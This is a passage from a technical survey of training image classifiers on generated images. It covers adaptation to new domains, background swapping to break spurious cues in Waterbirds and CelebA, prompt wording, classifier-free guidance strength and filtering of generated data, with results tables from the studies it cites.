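| DATUM | 38.2 | 29.5 | 71.6 | 78.4 | 75.2 |
| Domain Gap Embeddings | 44.0 | 35.0 | 72.6 | 78.9 | 78.1 |

The base model trained for 20 passes through the data and every other model trained for 20 more, so RandAugment is the fairer baseline. Domain Gap Embeddings beat RandAugment by 7 to 9 points on paintings and sketches and by 4 to 8 points on satellite images. On the satellite images, though, it beat the next-best generative method by a point or less. DA-Fusion, which was not designed to match a target domain, came close to it in all three regions, so much of the gain on satellite images may come from extra variety rather than from matching the newer images.

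The method needs few target images. Wang and colleagues used 64 unlabelled satellite images from each period to measure the change. In another experiment, they had labelled street scenes from a video game and 20 unlabelled Cityscapes photos. They edited the game scenes to look like Cityscapes and gave them to DAFormer, an unsupervised adaptation method, as extra unlabelled photos. DAFormer's score rose from 48.2 to 57.3. Because it uses the edited images without labels, small errors in layout should do less harm.

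This approach works only if CLIP can represent the difference between the original and new conditions and the generator can draw it. Wang and colleagues expect it to work poorly on medical X-rays. A particular camera's noise may be as hard to capture this way as in a prompt, since CLIP learned from captions.

### Inventing new conditions without target images

When no target images exist, a generator can try to cover a wider range of conditions and hope that the real one falls inside it. Noori, Cheraghalikhani and colleagues, in *FDS*, do this by mixing conditions they already have. They train one diffusion model on all the available styles, with prompts that name a class and a style. To draw a giraffe halfway between a photo and a sketch, the model starts both versions from the same noise, denoises them separately for some steps, and then blends them at every later step:

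z = α · z(photo) + (1 − α) · z(sketch)

A second variant blends the two encoded prompts from the start. Both need at least two styles in the training data.

FDS then filters the results using a classifier trained on the real images. It keeps only images that this classifier assigns to the intended class, and from those it selects the ones with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. The first rule removes images that no longer show the intended class, and the second removes easy ones. The first rule probably also discards correct images in styles so new that the classifier fails on them, which are the most valuable ones for an unseen condition. Noori and colleagues tested FDS on PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS, which combines four photo collections, and report better results than earlier methods. CDGA, an earlier interpolation method,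 needed about five million generated images for PACS alone.

*Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) learns styles that have no name. It first learns a word for each class from the training images, much as in textual inversion. It then learns a word for a style, using an objective that pushes the generated image away from every style on a list while keeping it recognisable as its class. The list starts with ordinary words such as "watercolor", and the method adds each new style to it so that later styles must differ from that one too. It then generates images from prompts containing these words, without a source photo.

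With one training style, average accuracy on PACS was 72.7, against 71.1 for the best earlier method in the comparison. It was 62.0 against 58.3 on OfficeHome, and 73.4 against 63.8 on VLCS. The VLCS result is more interesting because that dataset's collections differ mainly in background and viewpoint. On PACS, results varied widely with the training style. Classifiers trained on sketches scored 80.3, against 62.9 for the earlier method, but those trained on art scored 69.8 against 78.8, and those trained on cartoons also scored lower.

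Much of the gain came from a plain prompt, without learned styles. A classifier trained only on PACS sketches scored 27.5. Adding images generated from the prompt "a photo of a" plus the class name raised that to 66.9. Photos are one of the three test styles, so the prompt supplied a condition missing from the training data. On VLCS, the same prompt accounted for 6.3 of the 11.4 points that the full method gained over real images alone.

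Yuan and colleagues used text-to-image models for single-domain generalization two years before Xu and colleagues, who present their own work as the first to do so. The earlier study scored 82.3 on PACS, using prompts that named the test styles and a ResNet-18, the same size of network that Xu and colleagues used. Its baseline without generated images was also higher, at 58.7 against 46.6, so the two results are not directly comparable.

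### Test styles that the generator has already seen

In all these benchmarks, the "unseen" condition is new only to the classifier. The generator was trained on web images that surely included paintings, cartoons and sketches. The ten earlier augmentation methods did not draw on such images, which may explain part of the lead over them.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and tried to make the comparison fairer by editing the training images into every style except the one being tested. Average accuracy on PACS barely changed, from 76.4 to 76.0, but the effect depended on the training style. For classifiers trained on sketches, accuracy rose from 73.8 to 80.6. For those trained on photos, the usual case in practice, it fell from 62.9 to 57.5, slightly below the 58.4 of L2D, an earlier method that trains its own image-altering network. On NICO++, SDEdit without the test setting scored 70.9,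 almost the same as the best earlier augmentation.

Even this test only removes the style's name from the prompts. The generator was still trained on sketches, which may influence the cartoons it produces. Yuan and colleagues also searched the generated images for near-copies of test images and found none. That makes copying unlikely, but a generator can imitate a style well without reproducing any particular picture.

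Generated images may help less when the generator draws the new style poorly. Li and colleagues trained classifiers on 20 DomainNet photos per class, plus generated images whose prompts named the dataset's other styles. The generated images improved accuracy overall, but the improvement was limited on Quickdraw, a set of bare line doodles. The researchers think this is because the generator's own drawings look very different from the doodles.

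Generated images of a condition may not help a vision model even if the generator was trained on many real photos of that condition. In *Let Synthetic Data Shine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) added generated fog and rain images to the clear-day photos used to train an object detector. The detector's accuracy on real fog and rain did not improve significantly, and in some cases it fell. Foggy photos are common on the web, but the generated images clustered too tightly in feature space to represent the real ones. The researchers also suspect that the detector learned errors from the generated images, such as fog whose thickness varied in physically impossible ways.

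## Changing backgrounds to remove misleading cues

Training data sometimes lacks a condition for only some of the classes. For example, it may contain many gulls and many forests but almost no gulls in forests. If nearly every photo of a gull shows the sea, a classifier can score well just by recognising water. The sea background is then a spurious feature, which is a property of an image that predicts the label in most of the training data but not everywhere the model will be used.

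Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds data set to measure the problem. They cut birds out of photos and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. In the training set, about 95% of the birds have a matching background. In the test set, half of each kind do. *ExMap* (2024), a later study, lists the number of images in each group:

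| Bird and background | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |

Suppose a classifier uses only the background and labels an image "waterbird" whenever it detects water. It gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95.0%. On the test set it gets exactly half right, misclassifying every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of class and background, which is 0% for this classifier.

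Real networks also use the bird to some extent. A ResNet-50 trained by Sagawa and colleagues had an average accuracy of 97.3% (with the groups weighted as in training) and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. It classified every training image correctly, so it had presumably memorised many of the 56 waterbirds on land without learning what waterbirds have in common.

### What real images can do alone

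The simplest remedy needs no generator. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) randomly discarded training images until every group was the same size as the smallest. This leaves 224 images for Waterbirds, 56 from each of four groups, yet worst-group accuracy was 89.1%. Keeping all the images but drawing the rare groups more often gave 87.6%. Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues that gives more weight during training to whichever group has the highest error, scored 87.1%.

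Standard training scored 85.5% in the same study, far above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues found with the same kind of network. Idrissi and colleagues tuned the training settings for worst-group accuracy, using validation images with background labels. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy averaged over four benchmarks fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Comparisons between papers are therefore unreliable here, even when the papers use the same data and network.

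Deep feature reweighting, from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, 2022), also takes little compute. It retrains only a network's last layer, on a small set of real images in which the cue does not hold. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) found that this raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 72.9% to 92.6%, but questioned whether the network had stopped using the background. For Waterbirds, the small set usually comes from the validation images, which include 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Some of the gain may therefore come from having more real photos of waterbirds on land.

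All these methods need some images in which the cue fails. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) removed the 240 mismatched images from the Waterbirds training set. Worst-group accuracy fell to 27.6% for group DRO and 15.1% for deep feature reweighting.

### How a counterfactual image weakens the cue

A counterfactual image shows what a photo would look like if one thing about it were different. In a counterfactual for Waterbirds, the background changes while the bird and its label stay the same.

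In the original training set, 85.2% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of those on land. If an editor added a copy of every image with the opposite background, each background would appear with 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds. Waterbirds would then make up 23.2% of the birds on both backgrounds, so the background would no longer help to predict the label.

That calculation assumes that the classifier can't distinguish edited images from real ones. Among the edited images, the cue is reversed, and 98.4% of the birds on water are landbirds. A classifier that detects traces of the generator can learn that water indicates a waterbird in a real photo and a landbird in an edited one. This rule is right for 95% of the enlarged training set, but on real photos it is no better than the old one.

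Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) described this problem in *From Fake to Real* and proved that adding generated images to a biased data set cannot make the label independent of background and image source taken together, because the real images remain as biased as before. They propose training in two stages, first on generated images with equal numbers in every group and then on the real images.

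They tested it on SpuCo Animals, a dataset of dogs and birds with misleading backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 30.6% with real images alone, 59.5% when generated images filled out the rare groups, and 72.6% with the two stages. Reversing the order of the stages gave 59.6%.

Weakening the cue explains only part of such gains. In another test, the classifier had to recognise smiles in photos where gender was the misleading cue. Pretraining on balanced generated images raised worst-group accuracy from 58.9% to 82.3%. But pretraining on generated images with the same bias as the real ones raised it to 69.6%, so nearly half of the improvement did not depend on balance.

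### Separate networks for shape, texture and background

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, made counterfactual images with GANs. Their system has one network for an object's shape, one for its texture and one for the background. The shape network produces a mask m, which is close to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. A fixed formula then combines it with the texture f and the background b:

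x = m · f + (1 − m) · b

For ImageNet, all three networks start as copies of BigGAN. During training, they receive the same class and random numbers, and their combined image has to match the original BigGAN's output for that input. Extra loss terms keep the mask sharp, fill the texture image with patches of the object, and remove the object from the background. After training, each network can receive a different class. One resulting image has the shape of an ostrich, the texture of a strawberry and a diving scene in the background.

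Sauer and Geiger tested the idea on handwritten digits whose textures and backgrounds matched the digit in training but were random in testing. A classifier trained on the original images scored 10.1%, about the same as guessing. Adding images from an ordinary GAN raised accuracy only to 10.4%, because they kept the link between digit and texture. Counterfactual images broke that link, and adding them raised accuracy to 85.7%.

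Results on photos were weaker. On ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes, a standard classifier's accuracy fell 7.3 points, from 86.2% on backgrounds typical of the object's class to 78.9% on random ones. Training with counterfactual images reduced the drop to 3.3 points, but mostly by lowering accuracy on typical backgrounds to 83.4%. Accuracy on random backgrounds rose only to 80.1%.

### Replacing backgrounds with newer tools

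Current systems replace the background by inpainting. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) located each object with the detector Grounding DINO and outlined it with the segmentation model SAM. They then used FLUX.1-Fill, a diffusion model for inpainting, to make four versions of each training image with new backgrounds, from prompts such as "lake" or "forest". They trained the network to give similar features to versions of the same object, much as MixDiff does with a photo and its generated variation, and finished training with group DRO.

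The new method reached 92.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, or 89.6% without the pairing step, compared with 70.8% for standard training. Stronger methods that used only real images scored nearly as well, with deep feature reweighting at 92.3% and group DRO at 91.6%. On MetaShift, a collection of photos in different contexts, the new method scored 81.7%, compared with 72.8% for deep feature reweighting. But a method that recombines parts of existing images, without a diffusion model, reached 78.3%.

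Roder and Schweighofer also recombine existing images. They marked the birds in 287 Waterbirds photos on a coarse grid and trained a small network to find the birds in the rest. A GAN fills the hole each bird leaves, and the method pastes birds onto the completed backgrounds at random, without needing background labels. With all the mismatched images removed from the training set, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of about 92%. The best alternative, which needs a mask for every training image, reached 79.1%.

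The quality of the generated parts hardly mattered, since filling the holes with scrambled pixels or leaving them empty could work nearly as well. The benchmark may favour this method, though, because the Waterbirds test images were also made by pasting birds onto other backgrounds. In a real photo of a gull in a forest, the light on its feathers would also be different.

### Generating every group in equal numbers

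*Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (Basu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) generated whole images and tested several ways of making them resemble the training data. It used CelebA as well as Waterbirds. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photos in which the label is blond hair and the misleading cue is gender, and only 1,387 of its 162,770 training photos show blond men.

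Basu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with DreamBooth, which teaches a generator a new word for the subject of a few photos. In one version, they trained a separate DreamBooth model for each group. In another, they first clustered each group's photos by their CLIP features and trained a model for each cluster, because a group such as blond men contains many different-looking people. They generated 5,000 images per group and kept the 75% that CLIP rated best. They trained a ResNet-50 on these images, then retrained only its last layer on the real photos.

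The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. In the severe versions, 99.9% of the training images follow the misleading pattern.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Waterbirds, severe | CelebA, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, real images | 63.7 | 47.8 | 29.0 | 31.7 |
| Group DRO, real images | 91.4 | 88.9 | 23.5 | 27.2 |
| Stable Diffusion, not fine-tuned | 74.6 | 76.4 | 69.9 | 77.1 |
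| DreamBooth | 89.3 | 82.1 | 82.4 | 78.8 |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 81.8 |

On the original data sets, group DRO did better than any of the generators. DreamBooth's 89.3% on Waterbirds is close to what Idrissi and colleagues got from 224 real images, although they tuned their settings more. Clustering helped on CelebA but not on the original Waterbirds, where the groups are smaller.

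On the severe versions, the order reversed. Group DRO lost more than 60 points because it had too few rare images to learn from, while the two DreamBooth methods lost less than 7. To make waterbirds on land, Basu and colleagues used a generator fine-tuned on waterbirds on water and prompted it for a land background. Generated images were therefore most useful when the real data contained almost no examples of the combination.

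Generating more images made little difference. On Waterbirds, DreamBooth scored 89.3% with 5,000 images in total and 88.3% with 20,000, and the clustered version scored 87.8% and 88.8%. There were few fine-tuning photos, so further samples may have added little variety.

The two-stage training mattered much more. When Basu and colleagues mixed balanced generated images with the real ones in a single stage, worst-group accuracy was 77.9% on Waterbirds and 48.3% on CelebA. The CelebA score is almost the same as without generated images, as one would expect if the classifier had learned to treat real and generated images differently.

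### Masks, altered objects and the generator's own associations

A poor mask can carry the misleading cue into the new image. If the mask leaves a strip of water around every waterbird, the classifier can still use the water, whatever the new background shows. Roder and Schweighofer found that a coarse grid makes masks easier to learn but separates bird and background less precisely. In Sauer and Geiger's system, the texture image for a small bird high in the sky still contained large areas of sky. Some backgrounds also kept traces of the original object, such as a dog's snout.

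Masks do not help when the cue is part of the object. To turn a blond woman into a blond man, a generator has to redraw the person, and it may change the wrong thing. Basu and colleagues had this problem with UTKFace, a face dataset where the label is gender and the cue is age. For the severe version, they generated girls with models fine-tuned on boys, and some of the images still showed boys. Worst-group accuracy was 60.5% with clustered DreamBooth and 67.8% with Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning.

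The generator has also learned to associate subjects with certain backgrounds. When Basu and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a waterbird on land, more than half of the images contained water, even with "water" listed as something to avoid. These images keep the link between waterbirds and water that they were meant to break. A more specific prompt, such as "a flamingo on pavement", can help, but writing one requires knowledge of the subject.

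Newer generators still have this problem. *MineTheGap* (2025) searched for prompts for which a model keeps producing the same version of a scene when others would fit. Of the four models tested, Stable Diffusion 1.4 was the least biased and the newer FLUX.1 Schnell was the most biased. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) found that Gemini-3.1-Flash-Image draws ginger cats more often when the prompt describes a gentle cat than when it describes an aggressive one. A classifier of cat behaviour trained on such images could learn coat colour as a new misleading cue.

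### Finding the cue automatically

Most of these methods require the user to know the misleading cue in advance. Group DRO needs a label for the cue on every training image, and background swapping assumes the cue is in the background.

ExMap removes the need for these labels. It computes a heatmap for each image, showing which pixels influenced the prediction, and sorts the heatmaps into clusters that serve as substitute groups. On Waterbirds, deep feature reweighting scored 92.6% with these groups and 92.1% with the true ones. The clusters have no names, however, so a user doesn't learn from them what to write in an editing prompt.

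Newer tools describe the cue in words. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses an AI agent that proposes attributes a classifier might rely on, tests them and revises its list. *UNBOX* (2026) searches for words that generate images the classifier assigns to a class with high confidence, without needing the training data or access to the classifier's internals. For "baseball player", one classifier responded more to outdoor sports settings than to anything specific to baseball, and it confused the class with soccer.

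A user could turn such a description into prompts for new backgrounds, but would still have to decide which cues are misleading. For example, a playing field is a misleading cue for "baseball player", but replacing everything outside a tight mask around the player would also remove the bat, which is a useful cue.

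## Prompts, guidance strength and filtering

A generated image is useful for training if it shows what its label says and adds something the other images lack. These aims conflict. With a plain prompt and strong guidance, a generator produces a recognisable goldfish almost every time, but the pictures look alike. Looser settings give more varied pictures, but more of them contain no goldfish. The user can shift the balance by changing the prompt or guidance scale, or by discarding some images afterwards.

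Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, measured both sides of this trade-off, recognisability and diversity, for 54 combinations of generator, prompt type and guidance scale. For each combination, they generated 1.3 million images of the ImageNet classes, trained a vision transformer (ViT-B) on them and tested it on real ImageNet photos. They measured recognisability by how reliably a strong ImageNet classifier identified the intended class in 50 generated images per class, and diversity by how widely the images of a class spread out in that classifier's feature space.

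### What to write in the prompt

The table gives their results for Stable Diffusion at a guidance scale of 2, with an example prompt for the class "goldfish".

| Prompt | Example | Recognisability | Diversity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | "goldfish" | 0.60 | 0.72 | 47.8 |
| Name and definition | "goldfish", then "small golden or orange-red freshwater fishes" and so on | 0.62 | 0.70 | 45.1 |
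| Name, definition and random place | the same, then "inside ice skating rink" | 0.52 | 0.76 | 46.2 |
| One of 80 CLIP templates | "a good photo of the golden fish" | 0.51 | 0.79 | 49.9 |
| Sentence from a language model | "goldenfish on a shelf" | 0.32 | 0.85 | 38.4 |
| Caption of a real photo | "goldfish, fish is swimming in the water" | 0.57 | 0.76 | 55.0 |

Adding a random place to the prompt made the images more varied, but objects were more often hidden or missing, and accuracy rose by only a point. When the prompt gave a broader category ("cyprinid") instead of a definition, adding a place lowered accuracy from 45.2 to 43.9. The places were drawn from a list regardless of class, as in earlier work by Sariyildiz and colleagues, who combined every class with 365 scenes. They suggested matching scenes to classes as a next step, but also argued that impossible combinations could help,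 much as unrealistic augmentation does. The later study gives that argument little support, because the effect of adding places was small and inconsistent.

The language model's sentences did worst because so few of the resulting images showed the right object. The model was T5, which is old and small by current standards, so this result is weak evidence about captions from a modern one. In the NICO++ experiments described earlier, Yuan and colleagues got better results with a language model's fuller scene descriptions than with prompts that named only the setting and the class.

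Prompts based on captions of real photos worked best. Fan and colleagues had a captioning model describe ImageNet's training photos and put the class name in front of each caption. The prompts therefore contain the poses, accompanying objects and settings of real photos in roughly their real proportions. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) reports that detailed, varied captions matter even more for newer generators. But captions of clear-day photos describe clear days, so they can't supply a missing condition. The results on shifted tests are consistent with this. The generated sets in the next table have 4 million images each.

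| Training images | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million real photos | 68.8 | 18.7 | 42.2 | 31.2 |
| Class name, scale 7.5 | 25.8 | 3.1 | 26.0 | 16.3 |
| Class name, scale 2 | 44.3 | 7.9 | 49.2 | 29.6 |
| 80 templates, scale 2 | 47.4 | 9.5 | 66.4 | 42.6 |
| Captions, scale 2 | 52.7 | 12.5 | 48.4 | 28.6 |

Captions beat templates on the two sets of natural photos, by 5 points on ImageNet-V2 and 3 on ImageNet-A. On drawings and other renditions, templates did better by 14 to 18 points. CLIP's templates include phrases such as "a sketch of a" and "a cartoon", which directly describe the test condition. With 1 million training images of each kind, images generated from templates still beat real photos on ImageNet-R (52.9 to 40.3) and Sketch (33.5 to 29.4), so quantity doesn't explain their lead.

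If a missing condition has a name, it would therefore make sense to add it to captions of real photos. Fan and colleagues didn't test this, and a word may not be enough. As described earlier, Yeo and colleagues got only mild fog from the word "fog" alone.

### How guidance works

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the rule that most text-to-image models now use. At each denoising step, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler combines the two:

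guided prediction = (1 + λ) × conditional prediction − λ × unconditional prediction

The conditional prediction uses the prompt, while the unconditional prediction uses an empty prompt and so reflects what images look like in general. The difference between them is what the prompt contributes, and λ sets how much to exaggerate it. With λ = 0, the sampler uses only the conditional prediction. One network can make both predictions because training removes the label or caption from a random 10 to 20% of the examples.

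Software often uses a different scale for guidance strength. *Diffusion Sampling Path Tells More* (2025) gives the rule as w × conditional + (1 − w) × unconditional, so w = 1 + λ. Stable Diffusion's guidance scale is w, so its default of 7.5 means λ = 6.5.

Ideally, guided sampling draws images with a probability proportional to

p(image | prompt) × p(prompt | image)^λ

The second factor gives more weight to images whose prompt is easy to guess. Suppose the prompt is "dog" and two pictures are equally likely without guidance. One shows a dog in full view, with p(prompt | image) = 0.99. In the other, fog half hides the dog, and the probability is 0.5. At λ = 1, the foggy picture becomes about half as likely as the clear one. At λ = 6.5, it becomes about 1/85 as likely. Real samplers follow the formula only approximately, but strong guidance still suppresses hard examples. If the prompt is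 "a dog in fog", stronger guidance should instead favour unmistakable fog, though the foggy pictures will again resemble each other more.

### The best setting for training

Fan and colleagues varied the guidance scale for each type of prompt. The table shows accuracy on real ImageNet photos after training on 1.3 million images from Stable Diffusion.

| Guidance scale | λ | Class name | 80 templates | Captions |
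|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 48.1 | 49.0 | 54.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 47.8 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 44.9 | 48.8 | 54.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 41.6 | 46.6 | 51.1 |
| 6 | 5 | 33.6 | 42.2 | 47.0 |
| 7.5 | 6.5 | 31.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 |

From the first row to the last, the class-name images became more recognisable (0.50 to 0.78) but less diverse (0.78 to 0.54), and accuracy fell by 17 points. The losses were at least as serious under distribution shift. In the earlier table, raising the guidance scale from 2 to 7.5 nearly halved accuracy on ImageNet-R and Sketch. Guidance can be slightly stronger with varied prompts, because they supply some of the variety themselves.

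The default guidance strength is high because people judge generated images one at a time, and a clear, typical picture looks good. But a classifier learns from the whole set, and gains little from many pictures of the same pose. Two standard scores reflect this difference. The Inception Score is higher when a classifier can label each image with confidence, while FID compares the whole set with real images. In Ho and Salimans's experiments at 128 × 128 pixels, the Inception Score rose from 82 without guidance to 421 at λ = 4, the strongest setting they tried. FID was best at λ = 0.3, at 2.4, and worsened to 21.5 at λ = 4. Strongly guided images also had oversaturated colours, another difference from real photos.

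In a toy example with two classes, *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) shows how guidance removes outliers and gathers the samples in the middle of the distribution. The same trade-off appears in *EMGFlow* (2026), which generates electrical signals from muscles. With stronger guidance, the signals were easier to classify but covered less of the real data. Classifiers trained on the generated signals did best at the lowest guidance strength tried.

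The best guidance strength depends on the generator. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, Google's Imagen did best at 1.5 and Muse, another Google model, at 0.3, though the Muse value is probably expressed as λ.

### Filters and the images they remove

The commonest filter ranks images by CLIP similarity. CLIP converts an image and a text such as "a photo of a gull" into feature vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. The user keeps the top half, say. Basu and colleagues combined this score with a second one:

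score = α × similarity to the label text + (1 − α) × similarity to the average real image

The average is over the CLIP features of the real images in the group, so the second term favours generated images near the middle of the existing data.

A confidence filter uses a classifier trained on real images to remove generated images whose intended class gets a low probability. Selection for difficulty does roughly the opposite, keeping images that are hard for a classifier, such as those it classifies correctly at one point in training and misclassifies later. This risks keeping mislabeled images, because an image can also be hard when its label is wrong.

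A strict filter can remove the images that the user wanted. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 pictures meant to show gulls, 900 in sunshine and 100 in fog, and 90 of the foggy ones do show a gull. Fog hides part of the bird, so these pictures tend to get low scores. If all 100 fall in the bottom half, keeping the best 500 throws away 90 correct foggy pictures to get rid of 10 wrong ones. Ranking the foggy pictures only against each other and dropping the worst 20 could keep 80 correct ones. *Role-SynthCLIP* (2025) uses a similar safeguard for image–caption pairs. A model playing different roles writes the captions, and the filter keeps the best half within each role.

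In *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, Du, Zhao and Li (2026) compared several filters on data with a distribution shift. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on real images plus about as many generated ones. The average in the table also covers PACS and a texture benchmark.

| Selection | Waterbirds | CelebA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 78.5 | 68.3 |
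| CLIP similarity | 70.0 | 78.0 | 68.3 |
| Difficulty (forgetting during training) | 70.1 | 78.5 | 66.9 |
| Confidence, classifier trained on original data | 67.0 | 77.4 | 62.9 |
| Confidence, classifier trained on target data | 78.1 | 84.3 | 70.9 |
| Learned selection, earlier method | 72.2 | 76.0 | 68.8 |
| Learned selection, Du and colleagues | 81.8 | 85.0 | 73.8 |

The two confidence filters differ only in the data used to train the classifier. A classifier trained on the original condition has low confidence on the images that would be most useful for training it, and filtering with it lowered scores by 5.4 points on average. The same rule raised scores by 2.6 points when the classifier was trained on labelled images of the target condition. Filtering by CLIP similarity made almost no difference.

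Elsewhere, CLIP filtering worked less well than random selection. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*, trained a ViT-B on ImageNet's real images plus 3 million generated ones. Accuracy was 73.5% when they picked the generated images at random and 70.9% when they picked those with the highest CLIP scores. Without generated images, it was 64.2%.

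They attribute the loss to a preference for typical images, and found that images with high CLIP scores lie closer to typical real images than to unusual ones. But they found the same tendency in unfiltered generated images, which weakens that evidence. *Filter Like You Test* (2025), a study of real web photos, is consistent with their explanation. It reports that keeping the top 10% of images instead of the top 20% improved accuracy on ImageNet but lowered the average over 38 tasks.

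Filtering can still help when many images are wrong. *Scientific Image Synthesis* (2026) found that filtering improved test accuracy for models trained on generated scientific images, where a small drawing error can make the whole image incorrect.

### Splitting real images into typical and unusual ones

Liu and colleagues propose a filter that protects unusual images. For each real image, it finds the nearest other image of the same class in a feature space. Images that are the nearest neighbour of another image form the homogeneous set, and the rest form the heterogeneous set. For example, if A and B are each other's nearest neighbours, C is nearest to B, and D is nearest to C, then A, B and C are homogeneous and D is heterogeneous. About half the images in their datasets fell into each set.

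The method then scores each generated image g against a real image r:

score = (1 − α) × cos(g, r) − α × cos(a − r, g − r)

The first term is higher when the candidate g is more similar to the real image r. The second term uses a more typical reference point, a, which is the class average if r is homogeneous, or the closest homogeneous image if r is heterogeneous. This term is highest when g lies on the far side of r from a. The best candidates therefore resemble a real image but are less typical. The method picks images separately for the two sets, in proportion to their sizes, so typical images can't fill the whole selection.

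With 3 million added images selected this way, the ViT-B scored 74.0%, half a point better than with randomly chosen images. A ResNet-50 scored 73.3%, against 72.1% with random choice. Liu and colleagues also tested on nine shifted datasets, including ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, digitally damaged photos, and cartoon and drawing versions of ImageNet photos. They report that models trained on their selections did best throughout.

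These tests don't show that the method can supply a missing condition. The generators were trained on the same datasets as the classifiers, so the selection could only preserve more of the variety in those datasets. The method also needs real reference images from the target distribution. If all the references show clear days, the similarity term will lower a night image's score.

The best α, the weight on diversity relative to similarity, depended on the generator. For StyleGAN2, the weakest of the three generators tried on CIFAR-10, it was close to 0, which means selecting almost entirely for similarity. It was higher for better generators and for larger training sets. This may explain why filters that helped with early generators now have little effect or even do harm.

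### Steering the generator instead of filtering

In *Distribution-Aware Data Expansion with Diffusion Models*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024) correct images while the generator is still making them. Their method, DistDiff, computes the average features of each class and of three clusters within it. It then adds noise to a real image and starts denoising it. Partway through, it predicts the finished image and adjusts the intermediate one to bring that prediction closer to the class average and the nearest cluster average. The class average keeps the image recognisable, and the cluster averages preserve some of the variety within the class.

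On Caltech-101, a dataset of everyday objects, they generated five images for each real one. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch reached 83.1% with both kinds of average and 76.6% without them. Filtering the generated images with CLIP at several thresholds did no better than using Stable Diffusion's images unfiltered. Training on real images alone gave 66.7%, but that model probably had only a sixth as many updates. Adding MixUp, which blends pairs of photos and needs no generator, raised the real-only result to 78.6%.

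DistDiff's advantage shrank with a pretrained network. On Caltech-101, accuracy was 96.9% with real images and 97.0% with DistDiff. The gain was larger on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images very different from ordinary photos, where accuracy rose from 84.3% to 86.8% with plain Stable Diffusion and 89.5% with DistDiff. Like the homogeneous-heterogeneous split, DistDiff pulls generated images towards the real data the user provides, so it would need real images from a new condition to help with that condition.

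### Why learned selection is hard to train

A small selection network can also learn which training images help. It gives each image a weight, and the classifier takes a training step using those weights. Training then adjusts the selection network to lower the classifier's resulting error on labelled validation images. If the validation images come from the target condition, the weights should favour training images that help there.

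Du and colleagues found that the usual version of this method barely beat using no selection, and they explain why. In simplified form, the weight wᵢ of image i changes as follows:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + (η / S) × (aᵢ − ā)

Here aᵢ measures how well the training step computed from image i agrees with the step that would help on the validation images. ā is the weighted average of this agreement over the batch, S is the sum of the weights, and η is a step size. An image gains weight only if its agreement is above the average. As the images with the highest agreement gain weight, they raise the average, so more of the others fall below it. If the agreement values stayed fixed, one image would eventually have all the weight.

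In practice, a single image in a batch of 64 or 256 took between 5% and 25% of it. The next update then depends heavily on which images happened to be in the batch, and the selection network receives a very noisy training signal.

Larger batches reduce the noise. Average accuracy rose from 71.0% with batches of 64 to 72.7% with 256 and 73.8% with 1,024. The selection network also needs useful inputs. With raw pixels, accuracy was only 68.2%, about the same as with no selection. The best version received measurements such as each image's similarity to its nearest neighbours in the training and validation sets, its distance from the class average, and how often a classifier had forgotten it.

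All of this requires labelled images from the target condition. With five per class, the average over three benchmarks was 61.5%, compared with 57.8% without selection and 65.4% with the full validation set. The comparison did not include a method that simply added the validation images to the training set. This omission is important because the Waterbirds results described earlier show how much a few dozen real images of a rare combination can help.

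### What to check before training

A user can repeat Fan and colleagues' recognisability test by generating about 50 images per class and running a strong, independent classifier on them. Some classes will probably fail; tiger cats and vine snakes were among the worst for both Stable Diffusion and Imagen. A definition in the prompt may resolve an ambiguous class name, but if the generator can't draw the class, real photos are safer. A person should also check the labels on images of the target condition, because the classifier may fail in fog or at night.

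The diversity of the generated images is worth comparing with that of real images of the same class, but high diversity alone is weak evidence that the images are useful for training. The language-model sentences in the first table gave the most varied images and the lowest accuracy. After filtering, the user should count how many images of each condition remain and look at a sample of the rejected ones.

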